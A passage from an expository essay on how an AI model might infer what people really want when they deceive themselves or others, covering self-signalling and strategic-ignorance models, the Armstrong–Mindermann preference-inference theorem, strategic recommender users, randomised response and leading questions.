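| 6 | Admits | Denies; belief falls to 0 | Admits one time in four; otherwise belief falls to 1/3 |
| 8 | Denies; belief stays at 0.4 | Denies; belief falls to 0 | Denies; belief stays at 0.4 |

So a denial may reassure her completely, slightly or not at all. When λ is 8 and she sees through herself, denying the fear doesn't comfort her, but she still has to deny it because she would believe an admission. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec give the example of a doctoral student who keeps saying that she will finish her dissertation on time, even though this may not convince her, because she would believe herself if she said she wouldn't.

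An assistant that hears only Ruth's words but knows how much is at stake for her should not take them at face value. If everyone in her position would deny the fear, her denial should leave the assistant's probability that she is afraid at 0.4, even if Ruth has come to believe her own denial.

### Guessing the gender of Korean characters

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec tested the model with 85 Princeton students, none of them familiar with Korean writing. The students first classified 100 Korean characters as more male-like or more female-like, earning two cents for each answer that matched the majority of an earlier group. They then classified the same characters in a different order, but before each one appeared, they also had to guess which kind it would be. A guess could be right only by luck, and each correct one earned another two cents. Nobody learned their results until the end.

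A student who guessed "male" and then saw a character that looked female could accept that her guess was wrong or decide that the character looked male after all. The second option could only make her feel that she was doing well. It couldn't make the guess correct, because the earlier group had already fixed the answers, and it would probably lose her the money for classifying the character. The experimenters varied the temptation by offering a $40 bonus to the three best classifiers in one group of students and to the three best guessers in another.

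| Bonus for | Changed a classification to match the guess | Changed a classification to contradict the guess | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 18.3% of trials | 11.7% | 6.6 points |
| Guessing | 23.4% | 8.6% | 14.8 points |

People who were just unsure would change their answers in both directions about equally, so the excess of changes towards the guess measures self-deception. This excess was more than twice as large when the bonus was for guessing. In that group, 73% of students showed a statistically significant bias towards their guesses, compared with 53% in the other. The most biased students classified best in the first round, with 66.2% correct, but fell to 62.8% in the second.

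Some of the excess may come from a tendency to repeat the answer just given, but that wouldn't easily explain why the excess grew when the bonus was for guessing. The students' confidence also fits the model. Moderately biased students became more confident after a classification that matched their guess, but the most biased students did not. The gain in confidence peaked among students who classified about 65% of characters in line with their guesses. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec think students who seemed to guess right three times out of four could no longer believe it. They didn't measure awareness directly, so this is an inference, but it resembles what happened to the students who admitted cheating on the heart test.

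### Choosing not to find out

A person can avoid receiving bad news instead of misreading it. The economists Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti showed that this *strategic ignorance* can be a form of self-discipline for people who know they give in to temptation.

Suppose Ruth values promotion at 10 and the effort of preparing for the panel at −2.4. She thinks her chance of promotion is equally likely to be 80% or 40% if she prepares, and she has no chance if she doesn't. A colleague could tell her which figure is right. In advance, she would want to prepare in either case, because even a 40% chance is worth 4. But when it is time to start, she gives later rewards half their weight. If she knows her chance is 40%, it then feels worth only 2, and she gives up.

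| | If her chance is 80% | If her chance is 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| She asks | 5.6 | 0 | 2.8 |
| She doesn't ask | 5.6 | 1.6 | 3.6 |

If she doesn't ask, she works with an average chance of 60%, which feels worth 3, so she prepares. Ignorance helps her because it stops her from giving up too easily. If the lower chance were 20%, preparing at those odds would waste effort, and she would do better to ask.

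Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole extended this idea to self-confidence. In their work, a person may also forget or overlook discouraging evidence because optimism about her abilities will later keep her working. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) reviews this literature and distinguishes such practical benefits from the pleasure of thinking well of oneself or looking forward to a good future. *Heads in the Sand* (Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo, 2025) studies people who avoid free and useful information because it might make them dread the future. In its model, when one person's ignorance worsens another's prospects, it can encourage the other to stay ignorant too, because there is more bad news to avoid.

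People also avoid learning how their choices affect others. Tom, for example, might not ask who will have to work for his manager once he leaves. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, studied this by offering people a choice between option A, which paid the chooser $6, and option B, which paid $5. In the basic version, the chooser knew that A would give another person $1 and B would give that person $5. In the other version, a coin flip had decided whether the other person's payments were swapped, and the chooser could click a button to find out. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment with the same main title, repeated the experiment with 54 students, half of whom made the choices. They used paper folders, so that finding out took no more effort than not finding out, and nobody could know what any individual had chosen.

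| | Dana and colleagues | Larson and Capra |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up $1 when they knew it would help | 74% | 78% |
| Gave up $1 when it would help but they had to find this out | 37% | 22% |
| Chose not to find out | 44% | 53% |

Dana and colleagues conclude that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to others or to themselves. *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* explains the result with a self-signalling model. Someone who takes the extra dollar without looking can still believe she would have been generous if she had known.

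Many later experiments have found the same behaviour, but its frequency varies. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) combined 14 studies in which 1,492 of 3,332 people (45%) chose not to find out, with rates ranging from 16% to 73% across studies. Avoidance fell sharply in one experiment that showed people the payments unless they opted out, and some studies, including work in Norway, found no effect. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a larger analysis of 6,531 people, found that 40% avoided the information. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they received it automatically.

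It is less clear that people avoid the information mainly to protect their image. Exley and Kessler (2023) compared ordinary versions of the game with versions in which image shouldn't matter, and found that image concerns explained less of the avoidance than one might expect. Some people may not have been paying attention. So when someone skips a page about whom a decision will harm, an assistant can't tell whether she is avoiding it or in a hurry. It also shouldn't assume that her choice shows how little she cares about other people, because she might have chosen differently if she had seen the page first.

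### Why paying for the truth gets a sincere mistake

Economists have ways of rewarding people for reporting their beliefs accurately. Suppose the assistant asks Ruth how likely it is that the drive is her real reason, and that someone will eventually be able to establish the answer. If she reports a probability r, she will receive

£100 × [1 − (1 − r)²] if the drive is the reason

£100 × (1 − r²) if it isn't

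Whatever probability she believes, she expects to earn most by reporting it. Suppose she believes there is a 60% chance that the drive is the reason, while a fair reading of the evidence would put it at 10%. She expects to earn £76 if she says 60% and only £51 if she says 10%. In fact, saying 60% will earn her £66 on average, and saying 10% would earn her £91. She loses £25 by being honest, and she can't learn this from the terms of the reward. Multiplying the payments by ten would increase her loss to £250 but wouldn't change her answer.

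A more loyal assistant wouldn't change it either, so the argument for honesty has to assume self-knowledge as well as loyalty. If Ruth came to understand herself, she could tell a loyal assistant the truth, but she would then have something to hide from a disloyal one.

Belief-based utility also undermines the premise that the principal cares only about outcomes. Nadia doesn't want anyone else to know about her father, so she might speak freely to an assistant that could forget what she said. Ruth doesn't want to know about the panel herself, and even if the assistant promised not to tell anyone else, she would still know what she had admitted.

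### What higher stakes can change

One might reply that self-deceived people sometimes respond to incentives. The students who classified Korean characters deceived themselves less when the bonus was for classifying. Josh would look harder at the evidence about his chocolate if his job depended on it. If a reward can change what people believe, and not just what they say, perhaps it could change what Ruth believes too.

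The reply is partly right. In the self-signalling model, the part of the mind that chooses what to say has access to the deep belief and weighs the consequences. With λ at 8, Ruth would start admitting the fear when the help was worth more than 4.8 if she could see through her denials, or more than 8 if she took them at face value. On Mele's account, worse consequences of being wrong can make a person gather and weigh evidence more carefully, which improves her sincere answer. In both cases, the person had some access to the truth or to evidence for it.

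But the stakes have to reward accuracy more than the comforting answer. The bonus for guessing was also a large financial stake, and it went with more self-deception. The experiment had no group without a bonus, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from each bonus. Even when the bonus was for classifying, about half the students were significantly biased towards their guesses. If the assistant told Ruth that her whole career depended on understanding her feelings about the panel, that might raise both the value of the help and the pain of the admission. If both doubled, the help would be worth 8 and the pain of the admission would be 16 × 0.6 = 9.6, so she would still deny the fear.

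Rewarding accuracy also requires a correct answer to compare with the report. The experimenters had one for each character, but nobody has a list of Ruth's real motives. Her experience might eventually provide evidence, for example if she moved to the nearby branch and felt no better. But people can be slow to learn from such results. In *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, 36 people had access to the answers during one test and then predicted their scores on later tests without them. They predicted too high a score on each of the next two tests, and their predictions stopped being significantly too high only after those two disappointing results.

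The assistant might still learn something by changing Ruth's incentive to answer accurately. If she began to mention the panel after hearing that she could postpone it without penalty, she was probably at least partly aware of the truth, and her case would be closer to Tom's than it first seemed. If she kept blaming the drive, she might be fully convinced, the offer might be too small an incentive, or the drive might really be the reason.

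## Inferring needs from words and conduct together

If Ruth keeps blaming the drive after the assistant offers her a later panel, her answer still has several possible explanations. The assistant should decide how much to change its mind by comparing how often people with her problem would give that answer with how often everyone else would.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 people who ask for a job nearer home have an ill relative they need to reach quickly. The assistant's form has a box for anything else it should know. Half of the people with an ill relative leave the box blank, and so do all 70 of the others. That makes 85 blank boxes, 15 of them from people with an ill relative, so a blank box lowers the probability of the need from 30% to about 18%.

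Suppose that 30 of every 100 people have a bad manager, and that some people mention, without being asked, that they get on well with theirs. Suppose also that 60% of those with a bad manager say this, because they have a cover story to protect, compared with 30% of the rest. Then 18 people with a bad manager and 21 without one say it, so the remark *raises* the probability of a bad manager from 30% to 46%. An assistant that took the remark at face value would lower its estimate instead.

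Both results come from Bayesian updating, which can also be written in terms of odds:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report | need) / P(report | no need)

The last fraction is ½ for the blank box, which halves the odds, and 2 for the denial, which doubles them.

### Learning the need and the habit together

The assistant rarely knows a person's reporting habits in advance, so it has to work them out along with the need. Suppose that half of all people are candid and always say so if they have a bad manager, while the other half are guarded and always say that things are fine. In each group, 30% have a bad manager. The assistant then offers a transfer under the same manager, which 80% of people with a bad manager refuse, and 10% of the others. Out of 200 people:

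| | Say things are fine | Say so, then refuse the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Candid, bad manager (30) | 0 | 0 |
| Candid, no bad manager (70) | 70 | 7 |
| Guarded, bad manager (30) | 30 | 24 |
| Guarded, no bad manager (70) | 70 | 7 |
| **Chance of a bad manager** | 18% | 63% |
| **Chance of being guarded** | 59% | 82% |

Tom's refusal makes it more likely both that he has a bad manager and that he is guarded. If he later says he doesn't care much about pay, the assistant should give this less weight than it would have before he refused.

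All of this relies on figures that somebody had to find out. If the assistant had only people's replies, it would see that 15% of them mention a bad manager. That result fits equally well if 30% of people have a bad manager and half of those admit it, if 15% have one and all of them admit it, or if 60% have one and a quarter of those admit it. Hearing from a million more people would make the 15% estimate more precise, but it would not show which of these is true.

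### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general version of this. They divide a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns what she wants into behaviour and contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. Together these produce her policy π (what she would do in every possible situation), so p(R) = π. An observer would like to know p and R but can see only π. The theorem is:

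for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π

The one-line proof uses a planner p that ignores whatever reward function it receives and always produces the person's policy, π. So any set of wants is compatible with any behaviour, provided the person is irrational in the right way. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer or in new situations can't help.

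Tom's refusal of the branch job, for example, has at least four readings:

- he wants to get away from his manager, and acts sensibly;
- he wants to stay with his manager, and always does the opposite of what would serve him;
- he wants nothing, and acts from habit;
- he wants only to do whatever he in fact does.

Somebody could extend each of these to cover everything Tom does, and they would all predict the same behaviour. But an assistant that believed he wanted to stay with his manager would try to reunite them. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the assistant does, behaviour alone can't rule out a reward function by which it loses at least half as much as it possibly could.

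The assistant can't rule out the readings that seem silly just by preferring the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward function that fit Tom also produce his policy, so a program for them can't be much shorter than a program for the policy alone. The readings on which he wants nothing, or wants only to do what he does, add just a few lines to that program, so they are among the simplest available. Reversing both his wants and the way he pursues them also takes only a few extra lines, so the reading on which Tom wants his manager and always defeats himself is about as simple as the one on which he wants to leave.

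Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the reading most of us would accept is more complicated than these readings. It has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and change their minds when someone argues with them. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture and support it mostly with qualitative arguments.

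### Objections to the theorem

One critic objects that the argument would also undermine physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions. Someone could put the history of the universe into the laws and leave the starting conditions empty, much as the silly readings put all of Tom's behaviour into his planner. Yet preferring simple explanations seems to work well for physicists. The critic adds that if a person's behaviour really does come from wants and plans, the sensible reading could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate that behaviour, because the silly readings would all be slightly longer.

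Armstrong answers that prediction is enough in physics but not when inferring preferences. If two physical theories make exactly the same predictions, no data will ever change their relative probability, but *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that this doesn't matter in practice because either theory can be used to predict. An assistant that could predict Tom perfectly would still have to decide which outcome to help him reach. *preferences as an instinctive stance* similarly distinguishes treating someone as having beliefs and goals in order to predict him from ascribing preferences to him in order to satisfy them.

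The critic seems right that nobody has shown the sensible reading to be more complicated than its rivals. But the reversed reading is a problem either way. Under the usual way of applying Occam's razor, each extra bit of program halves a reading's weight. If reversing the signs takes ten bits, the reversed reading gets about a thousandth of the sensible one's weight, which might be small enough. If it takes two bits, the reversed reading gets a quarter. The number of bits depends on the programming language, and the assistant can't learn which language to use from anything Tom does.

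A second objection is that people work out what others want all the time. Tom's friends would know that he wanted to leave, and they would mostly agree with one another. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these *normative assumptions*. The theorem shows that an assistant needs some normative assumptions that it can't get from behaviour alone, but it doesn't rule out learning what people want.

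It might also help to look inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been playing as if he has it. She calls his bet. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants Bob, hopes to flatter him by losing, and has judged from his confidence that he will beat her. Her action is the same, but the reasoning that produced it is different. If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code and see whether it consulted the cards or Bob's behaviour. Even then, one would have to know that the variable labelled "cards" really stood for the cards, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain that way. (In real life we would watch what Alice did when she could see Bob's hand. That would usually settle it, but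 only because we would be assuming that she isn't systematically defeating herself.)

### An observer who trusts the wrong kind of speech

Asking people what they want is not enough, because answering a question is also behaviour, and an observer needs assumptions about which answers are sincere. Armstrong illustrates this with an alien who comes to study humans. Members of her species say what they mean in public and under strong emotion, while their calm private talk is a social convention that nobody takes seriously. She naturally assumes that humans are the same.

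She finds plenty of evidence for this. People praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, but they also obey the powerful, so their conduct matches the praise. Some people write calm essays about how authentic strong emotion is, and she takes these essays as accidental admissions of the truth. Public speeches contradict one another, but so do private conversations, and she has theories to explain both.

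Suppose we notice her mistake and try to correct it. We would probably take her aside and explain calmly, which is the kind of speech she discounts. She might calmly agree out of politeness, and we could take a long time to realise that she hadn't changed her mind. If we then made the same point in public with great feeling, other people would be contradicting us just as loudly, and our performance would look forced. She would conclude that when humans act out their private opinions in public, they don't mean those either. This would be true, since we would be putting on an act for her benefit, but adding it to her theory would make her even harder to correct.

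Two replies limit what the story can show. One is that a sensible alien would be less certain and would consider several theories about human sincerity at once. That would help unless she gave the theory that calm private speech is sincere a probability of zero, which no evidence could raise. The other is that she could run a test. She could find a fact that people have a motive to lie about, such as who broke a window, and check whether their public or private statements match what happened. This would help her learn when people lie about such facts, but to apply the result to what people want, she would have to assume that they are sincere about both in the same circumstances.

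Armstrong also accepts that what people say calmly and in private isn't always sincere. Some people say things in anger that they don't mean, but others can't admit what they think until they're angry. If Tom calmly blames the commute on Monday and shouts on Friday that he can't stand his manager, most of us would believe the shouting. An assistant trained to discount emotional outbursts would misread him.

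### What can break the tie

One way to supply the missing assumptions is to write down the mistakes people are likely to make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and tendency to give in to temptation together. In their example, someone walks to lunch through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop.

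The model allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away is worth only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, the café is worth 10 and the doughnut 6. When the doughnut shop is three steps away and the café five, the doughnut feels worth 6/4 = 1.5 and the café 10/6 ≈ 1.7, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut feels worth 6 and the café, now two steps away, only 10/3 ≈ 3.3, so she goes in there instead. A person who foresees this will take a longer route that avoids the shop.

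Evans and colleagues tested their model on a walker's choices at three lunches. She ate doughnuts at two of them and took the long way round to the café at the other. A model that leaves out temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as a random error. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because somebody who preferred doughnuts would have had no reason for the detour. When they showed the same lunches to 50 people, 54% also thought she preferred the café.

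Both figures are fairly close to an even split, and the walker was fictional, so neither can be checked against her real preferences. The experiment shows that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, which is useful for giving a machine the assumptions that people share. It also shows how easily the same behavior can be explained in other ways. If the noodle shop is closed and the walker may not know it, the detour could just be a failed attempt to get noodles. When people had seen no earlier lunches, they explained her route by false beliefs or simple preferences more often than by temptation.

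A model that relies on a list of biases can also account only for what is on the list. Researchers discussing assistance games have described a person who wants to solve a puzzle but can't do it without a hint. An assistant that assumes she always plays as well as possible will see her give up, infer that she doesn't want the solution, and withhold the hint. Similarly, the lunch model has no entry for beliefs people hold for comfort, so it would have to explain Ruth's complaints about the drive as a preference, an ordinary false belief or noise.

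Labelled examples can fill some of these gaps. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) is part of a line of work that tries to learn how people go wrong rather than assume it in advance. If an assistant has some cases where it knows both what people wanted and what they did, it can learn how wants lead to actions and apply that to new cases. Suppose it knows that 50 former clients had bad managers, and that 25 of them said things were fine. Half of such people therefore hide it, so if 15% mention a bad manager, 30% have one.

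The people whose secrets come out may not be typical. If they were less guarded than most, and only a quarter of them had hidden the problem, the assistant would calculate that 15/0.75 = 20% of people have a bad manager and miss a third of those who do. Language models learn from a lot of writing in which people describe what others want and hide, so their starting knowledge is much closer to that of Tom's friends than to the alien's. But much of that writing records people's guesses about each other, which can be wrong even when they are widely shared.

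The assistant can also compare several channels. Suppose it has three yes-or-no signals about whether each person has a bad manager, taken from an interview, an anonymous staff survey and whether the person refuses transfers. The three signals can combine in eight ways, and the frequencies of those combinations give seven independent numbers. The unknowns also number seven, because the assistant needs to find how many people have a bad manager and how often each channel gives a "yes" for those who do and for those who don't. If the channels' errors are independent of one another, it can usually solve for all seven without being told who has a bad manager. Two channels would not be enough, since they would give only three numbers for five unknowns.

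Even the three-channel method leaves one ambiguity. The numbers fit equally well if we swap "has a bad manager" and "doesn't" and suppose that every channel is wrong more often than right. This is the same problem as the reversed Tom. To rule him out, the assistant needs an assumption, such as the mild one that most channels are right more often than not.

Independent evidence is harder to get. If Tom sorts vacancies by distance to support his cover story, the same motive shapes his clicks and his words, and counting them as two pieces of evidence would make the assistant overconfident. If each alone would favour "the commute" by three to one, the assistant would combine them into nine to one, even though the clicks added nothing. It would do better to look for evidence from settings where he has different things to lose. Tom wants recruiters to think he is easy to work with, so he may be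 franker in an anonymous survey that no recruiter will read.

### Is conduct more honest than speech?

Economists have traditionally preferred to infer what people want from what they choose rather than what they say. Choices have an advantage over words when a false choice would leave the person with something she doesn't want, as when Carla has to sit in a room at 34 degrees. They can also be informative when she would be honest but can't explain herself.

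Ellis and Huang tested this second advantage in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026). They had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them. Everyone then made 13 new choices, and the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict these from different information. People could win money from the lotteries the AI picked, so they had a reason to write good instructions.

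| What the AI had | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| A description that an AI wrote from those choices | 73% |

Two well-chosen earlier choices were enough to do as well as people's written instructions. The AI-written descriptions did nearly as well as the choices, so the information could be put into words, but people had trouble finding the right ones. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI's. People also used words such as "highest" and "chance" much more often, while the AI wrote about "expected value".

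Choices worked better on average, but instructions worked better for 28% of people. Choices helped most with people whose decisions broke the standard rules of expected utility, perhaps because their preferences take more explaining. People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the agent that predicted them better, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

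This tests whether people can describe their preferences, so we can't learn much from it about honesty. Nobody had a reason to be ashamed of their taste in lotteries, and Ellis and Huang leave the effects of wanting to look good to later work. The scoring also favoured past choices over instructions, because the AI was scored on predicting further choices. If someone repeatedly makes the same mistake, an AI that has seen her earlier choices can score well by predicting that she will make it again. Her instructions might describe what she would choose if she avoided the mistake, and an AI that followed them would then score worse. An assistant trying to serve her, not just predict her choices, might do better to follow the instructions.

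An assistant that has both a person's words and a record of their conduct may have to decide which to trust. When the two led to different predictions, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time, while another model, GPT-5.4, followed them 49% of the time. So what an assistant concludes about a person can depend on a tendency its developer may never have chosen.

### When people know what their conduct will teach

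People can also change their conduct when they know that somebody is learning from it. Recommendation systems, for example, treat clicks, ratings and viewing time as signs of what users like. In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) found in a large online survey that people choose some of what they watch or hear to influence what the system shows them later.

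Cen, Ilyas and colleagues measured this in an experiment (*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, 2024). They define it by comparing a naive user, who does whatever she enjoys most now, with a strategic user, who maximises her total enjoyment over all the recommendations to come. Suppose watching a cat video is worth 3 to a strategic user, but she believes it will fill her next ten recommendations with cat videos worth 1 each, instead of a mixture worth 2 each. She would gain 3 now and lose 10 later, so she skips a video she would have liked.

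In one experiment, researchers built a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657 people who used it for two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random throughout. Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the system would give more weight to their "likes" and "dislikes", and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The first group rated 11.7 songs on average and the second 6.4. Separately, half of all participants expected personal recommendations at the end. On average, they rated 3.6 more songs than the other half and skipped three more within the first five seconds.

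Some people may have been doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. This can't be the whole explanation, because people who were told about listening time, but not about ratings, rated fewer songs than people who were told nothing about the system. Expecting recommendations also changed how people used buttons they hadn't been told the system tracked. However, the stakes were low, and users of real platforms have to guess what the system tracks, so the results may not apply there.

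When Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they did anything similar on their own accounts, about 47% described doing so, although ChatGPT classified the answers and its results varied a good deal between runs. Participants' motives differed in a way that matters to an assistant. One person gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they loved the band and wanted more punk. The rating misreported their opinion of the song but helped the system learn their taste, like the principal's choice to make one paperclip and one staple. Others wanted to keep the system from knowing them too well. One clicked "like" on things they disliked and "dislike" on things they enjoyed, trying "to be purposefully unpredictable". Another searched for anything embarrassing only in a private browser window, so their most sensitive interests would be missing from the record.

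Clicking "like" is free and takes almost no effort, so it is closer to saying something than to buying something, even though a recommendation system records likes and purchases alike as behaviour. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) points out that a user's response to a recommendation can depend on the algorithm behind it as well as on the recommendation itself. This makes it risky to compare behaviour under two algorithms. If a company changes its system and people start clicking "like" more often, they may be enjoying the results or working harder to correct them.

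Changing how a system uses people's behavior can give them less reason to distort it. Someone with unusual tastes may avoid a popular song she enjoys for fear that a music recommender will classify her as a typical listener. According to a seminar abstract from the Linde Institute, Haupt and colleagues therefore suggest telling users that the system won't base recommendations on content that nearly everyone likes. She could then play the song without worrying about how it would affect her recommendations.

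### When conduct is sincere but still misleading

Conduct can also mislead when nobody is trying to influence anything. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform whose operators want to make users happy but can see only how much they use it. The users in the model make choices in the moment that conflict with what they actually want, so they may spend hours on the platform and get very little from it. The operators can also keep making changes that increase use until people suddenly quit altogether.

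In this model, some changes to the content make people both use the platform more and enjoy it more, while others increase use but make people less happy. An observer who sees only hours of use can't tell these apart. The observer would also need a model of temptation, like the one for the lunchtime walker, or another source of evidence, such as asking people the next day whether they were glad they had stayed.

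Conduct isn't generally more reliable than speech. Tom can distort both. Nadia's search for jobs that allow sudden absences may reveal more than she has said, unless she uses a private browser window. Ruth sincerely believes what she says, but she is wrong, and the most useful evidence of her need is probably when she began to complain.

The assistant can estimate how useful this coincidence is. In the first example of a refused transfer, 10 of the 100 people dread a promotion panel and 90 have other reasons for wanting to move. Suppose that each of them began to mind the drive at some point in the last six years, and that the firm nominated each of them for promotion once in that time. If half of those who dread the panel began to mind the drive in the month of their nomination, that makes five people. Among the other 90, the two events would fall in the same month only by chance, about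 one time in 72, or 1.25 people on average. The coincidence therefore raises the probability that Ruth dreads the panel from 10% to 5/6.25, or 80%. Her statement that the drive is the reason doesn't lower this, because everyone in the example says the same.

The calculation is fair only if the assistant had the panel in mind before it looked at the dates. If it had searched six years of her calendar for anything that happened in the right month, it would very likely have found something, and the match would mean much less. A prediction that came true would be better evidence. For example, if the firm froze all promotions, Ruth would probably lose interest in the branch, while someone who really minded the drive would still want to move.

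## Ways of asking that make candour easier

The assistant can suspect the panel from the dates in Ruth's calendar. Those dates don't help Ruth see it, but a good question might. Nadia and Tom already know their reasons, so they need a different kind of help. Nadia is afraid of who might hear the answer, and Tom is afraid of how it will make him look. A way of asking that removes one of these obstacles may not remove the others.

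### Hiding one answer among many

Suppose Nadia's firm asks all its staff whether a relative's illness might make them leave work at short notice. Nadia would probably say no. In 1965 Stanley Warner proposed a way around this called *randomised response*. In one common version, each person tosses a coin that nobody else sees. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they say yes whatever the truth is. If π is the true share of people with an ill relative, then

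share who say yes = ½ + ½π

so if 62% say yes, π is 24%. Of every 100 people, all 24 with an ill relative say yes, along with 38 of the others. A single yes therefore gives only a 24/62, or 39%, chance that the person has an ill relative, and Nadia can say yes without giving herself away.

The coin adds noise, so the firm needs about five times as many answers to match the precision of honest direct replies. People also have to follow the coin. If five of the 50 people who throw tails say no anyway, 57% say yes and the estimate drops from 24% to 14%. This happens in practice. In nine experiments published in 2018, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and colleagues found that people worried that an innocent yes would look like an admission. The method sometimes gave lower and less accurate estimates than a direct question, and some estimates were negative.

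Drazen Prelec, who also worked on self-signalling, proposed rewarding honesty instead. His *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer then earns

log (share of people who gave it / average share that people predicted)

Prelec's method gives higher scores to answers that prove more common than respondents predicted. If 24% say yes and the average prediction was 12%, each person who said yes scores log 2, while each who said no loses a little. This favours honesty because people tend to treat their own situation as evidence about other people's. Someone with an ill relative will expect such illness to be more common than her colleagues think, so she will expect "yes" to score well. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium when many respondents share the same starting beliefs. In 2012 John, Loewenstein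 and Prelec used the method on over 2,000 psychologists, with donations to charity as the reward. The share who admitted to falsifying data rose from 0.6% to 1.7%.

Both methods work much better for a population than for one principal. The truth serum can't score a lone answer without others to compare it with, and it would reward Ruth for a sincere mistake. With randomised response, a single yes from Nadia is too weak to act on, and asking her again with a new coin toss would remove her protection, because each yes doubles the odds that she has an ill relative. Five in a row would raise the probability from 24% to 91%. Any set of answers informative enough for the assistant to plan around her father would also expose her. But the firm could learn that a quarter of its staff have this need and let everybody leave at short notice, so that Nadia wouldn't have to tell anyone.

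An assistant that serves only Nadia can reduce her exposure by asking for less. It can ask whether she might ever have to leave within minutes, without asking why, or let her choose between packages as a negotiator would. People often fear being identified. In the survey reported in *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, people were more comfortable giving chatbots sensitive health information than identifying details. Nadia can't easily separate the two, because the assistant has to put her name on an application.

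It could also promise confidentiality, but it may not control what happens to the record. In May 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. So an assistant usually can't promise that nobody will ever see an answer. It could truthfully say what it won't tell her employer, and how long its operator normally keeps the conversation. As with the promise about Tom's pay cut, she has more reason to believe a commitment that would be hard to break, such as one backed by a system that never stores her answer.

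### Questions that assume a problem

Tom can avoid an open question without lying. If the assistant asks what he can say about his job, he can talk about the drive. In *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth* (2018), Julia Minson and colleagues compared three kinds of question. For Tom they might be:

- "What can you tell me about your job?"
- "You get on with your manager, don't you?"
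- "What problems do you have with your manager?"

People disclosed more undesirable behaviour at work when the question presupposed a problem, as the last one does, than when it presupposed that all was well or didn't mention problems. The same was true in face-to-face recruitment meetings. Another of their studies suggested that people who hear a question presupposing a problem infer that the asker is assertive and already knows something, so evasion looks riskier.

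These were strategic settings, in which the person answering had something to gain by hiding the truth from the person asking. Tom's assistant is on his side, and a question that sounds like an accusation might make him doubt that. It may also draw false admissions. Suppose 30 of every 100 people have a bad manager. A neutral question gets 15 of them, and nobody else, to say so. The presupposing question gets 25 of them to say so, but 14 of the other 70 also complain because the assistant seems to expect it.

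| | Neutral question | Presupposing question |
|---|---|---|
| People who report a problem | 15 | 39 |
| Chance that a report is true | 100% | 64% |
| Chance of a bad manager if they report nothing | 18% | 8% |

With these invented figures, the presupposing question finds more of the people with bad managers and makes "no problems" more believable. But the assistant can no longer take a complaint at face value, and it would be wrong to assume that all 24 extra reports come from people with bad managers.

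A leading question can also change what the person believes. In a 1974 experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, students watched a film of a car accident. The experimenters asked some of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and others how fast when they "hit" each other. A week later, 16 of the 50 students in the first group remembered seeing broken glass that wasn't in the film, compared with 7 of 50 in the second.

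Pressure can have a stronger effect. Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel (1996) falsely accused students of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key. Of these students, 69% signed a confession, and 28% came to believe they had done it. The danger is greatest for someone like Ruth, who can't check the assistant's explanation against a clear memory of her own motives. If it told her its analysis of her calendar had found the real reason, she might agree even if the matching dates were a coincidence, and her agreement would then look like confirmation.

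The assistant could avoid some of this by assuming there is more than one reason without saying which. It might tell Tom that people usually want to move for several reasons, then ask which of these matter to him: pay, the drive, the manager or something at home. He would find that harder to evade than an open question, and it doesn't push him towards one answer. The contents of the list still matter, because people may pick a reason they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

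### Is it easier to tell a machine?

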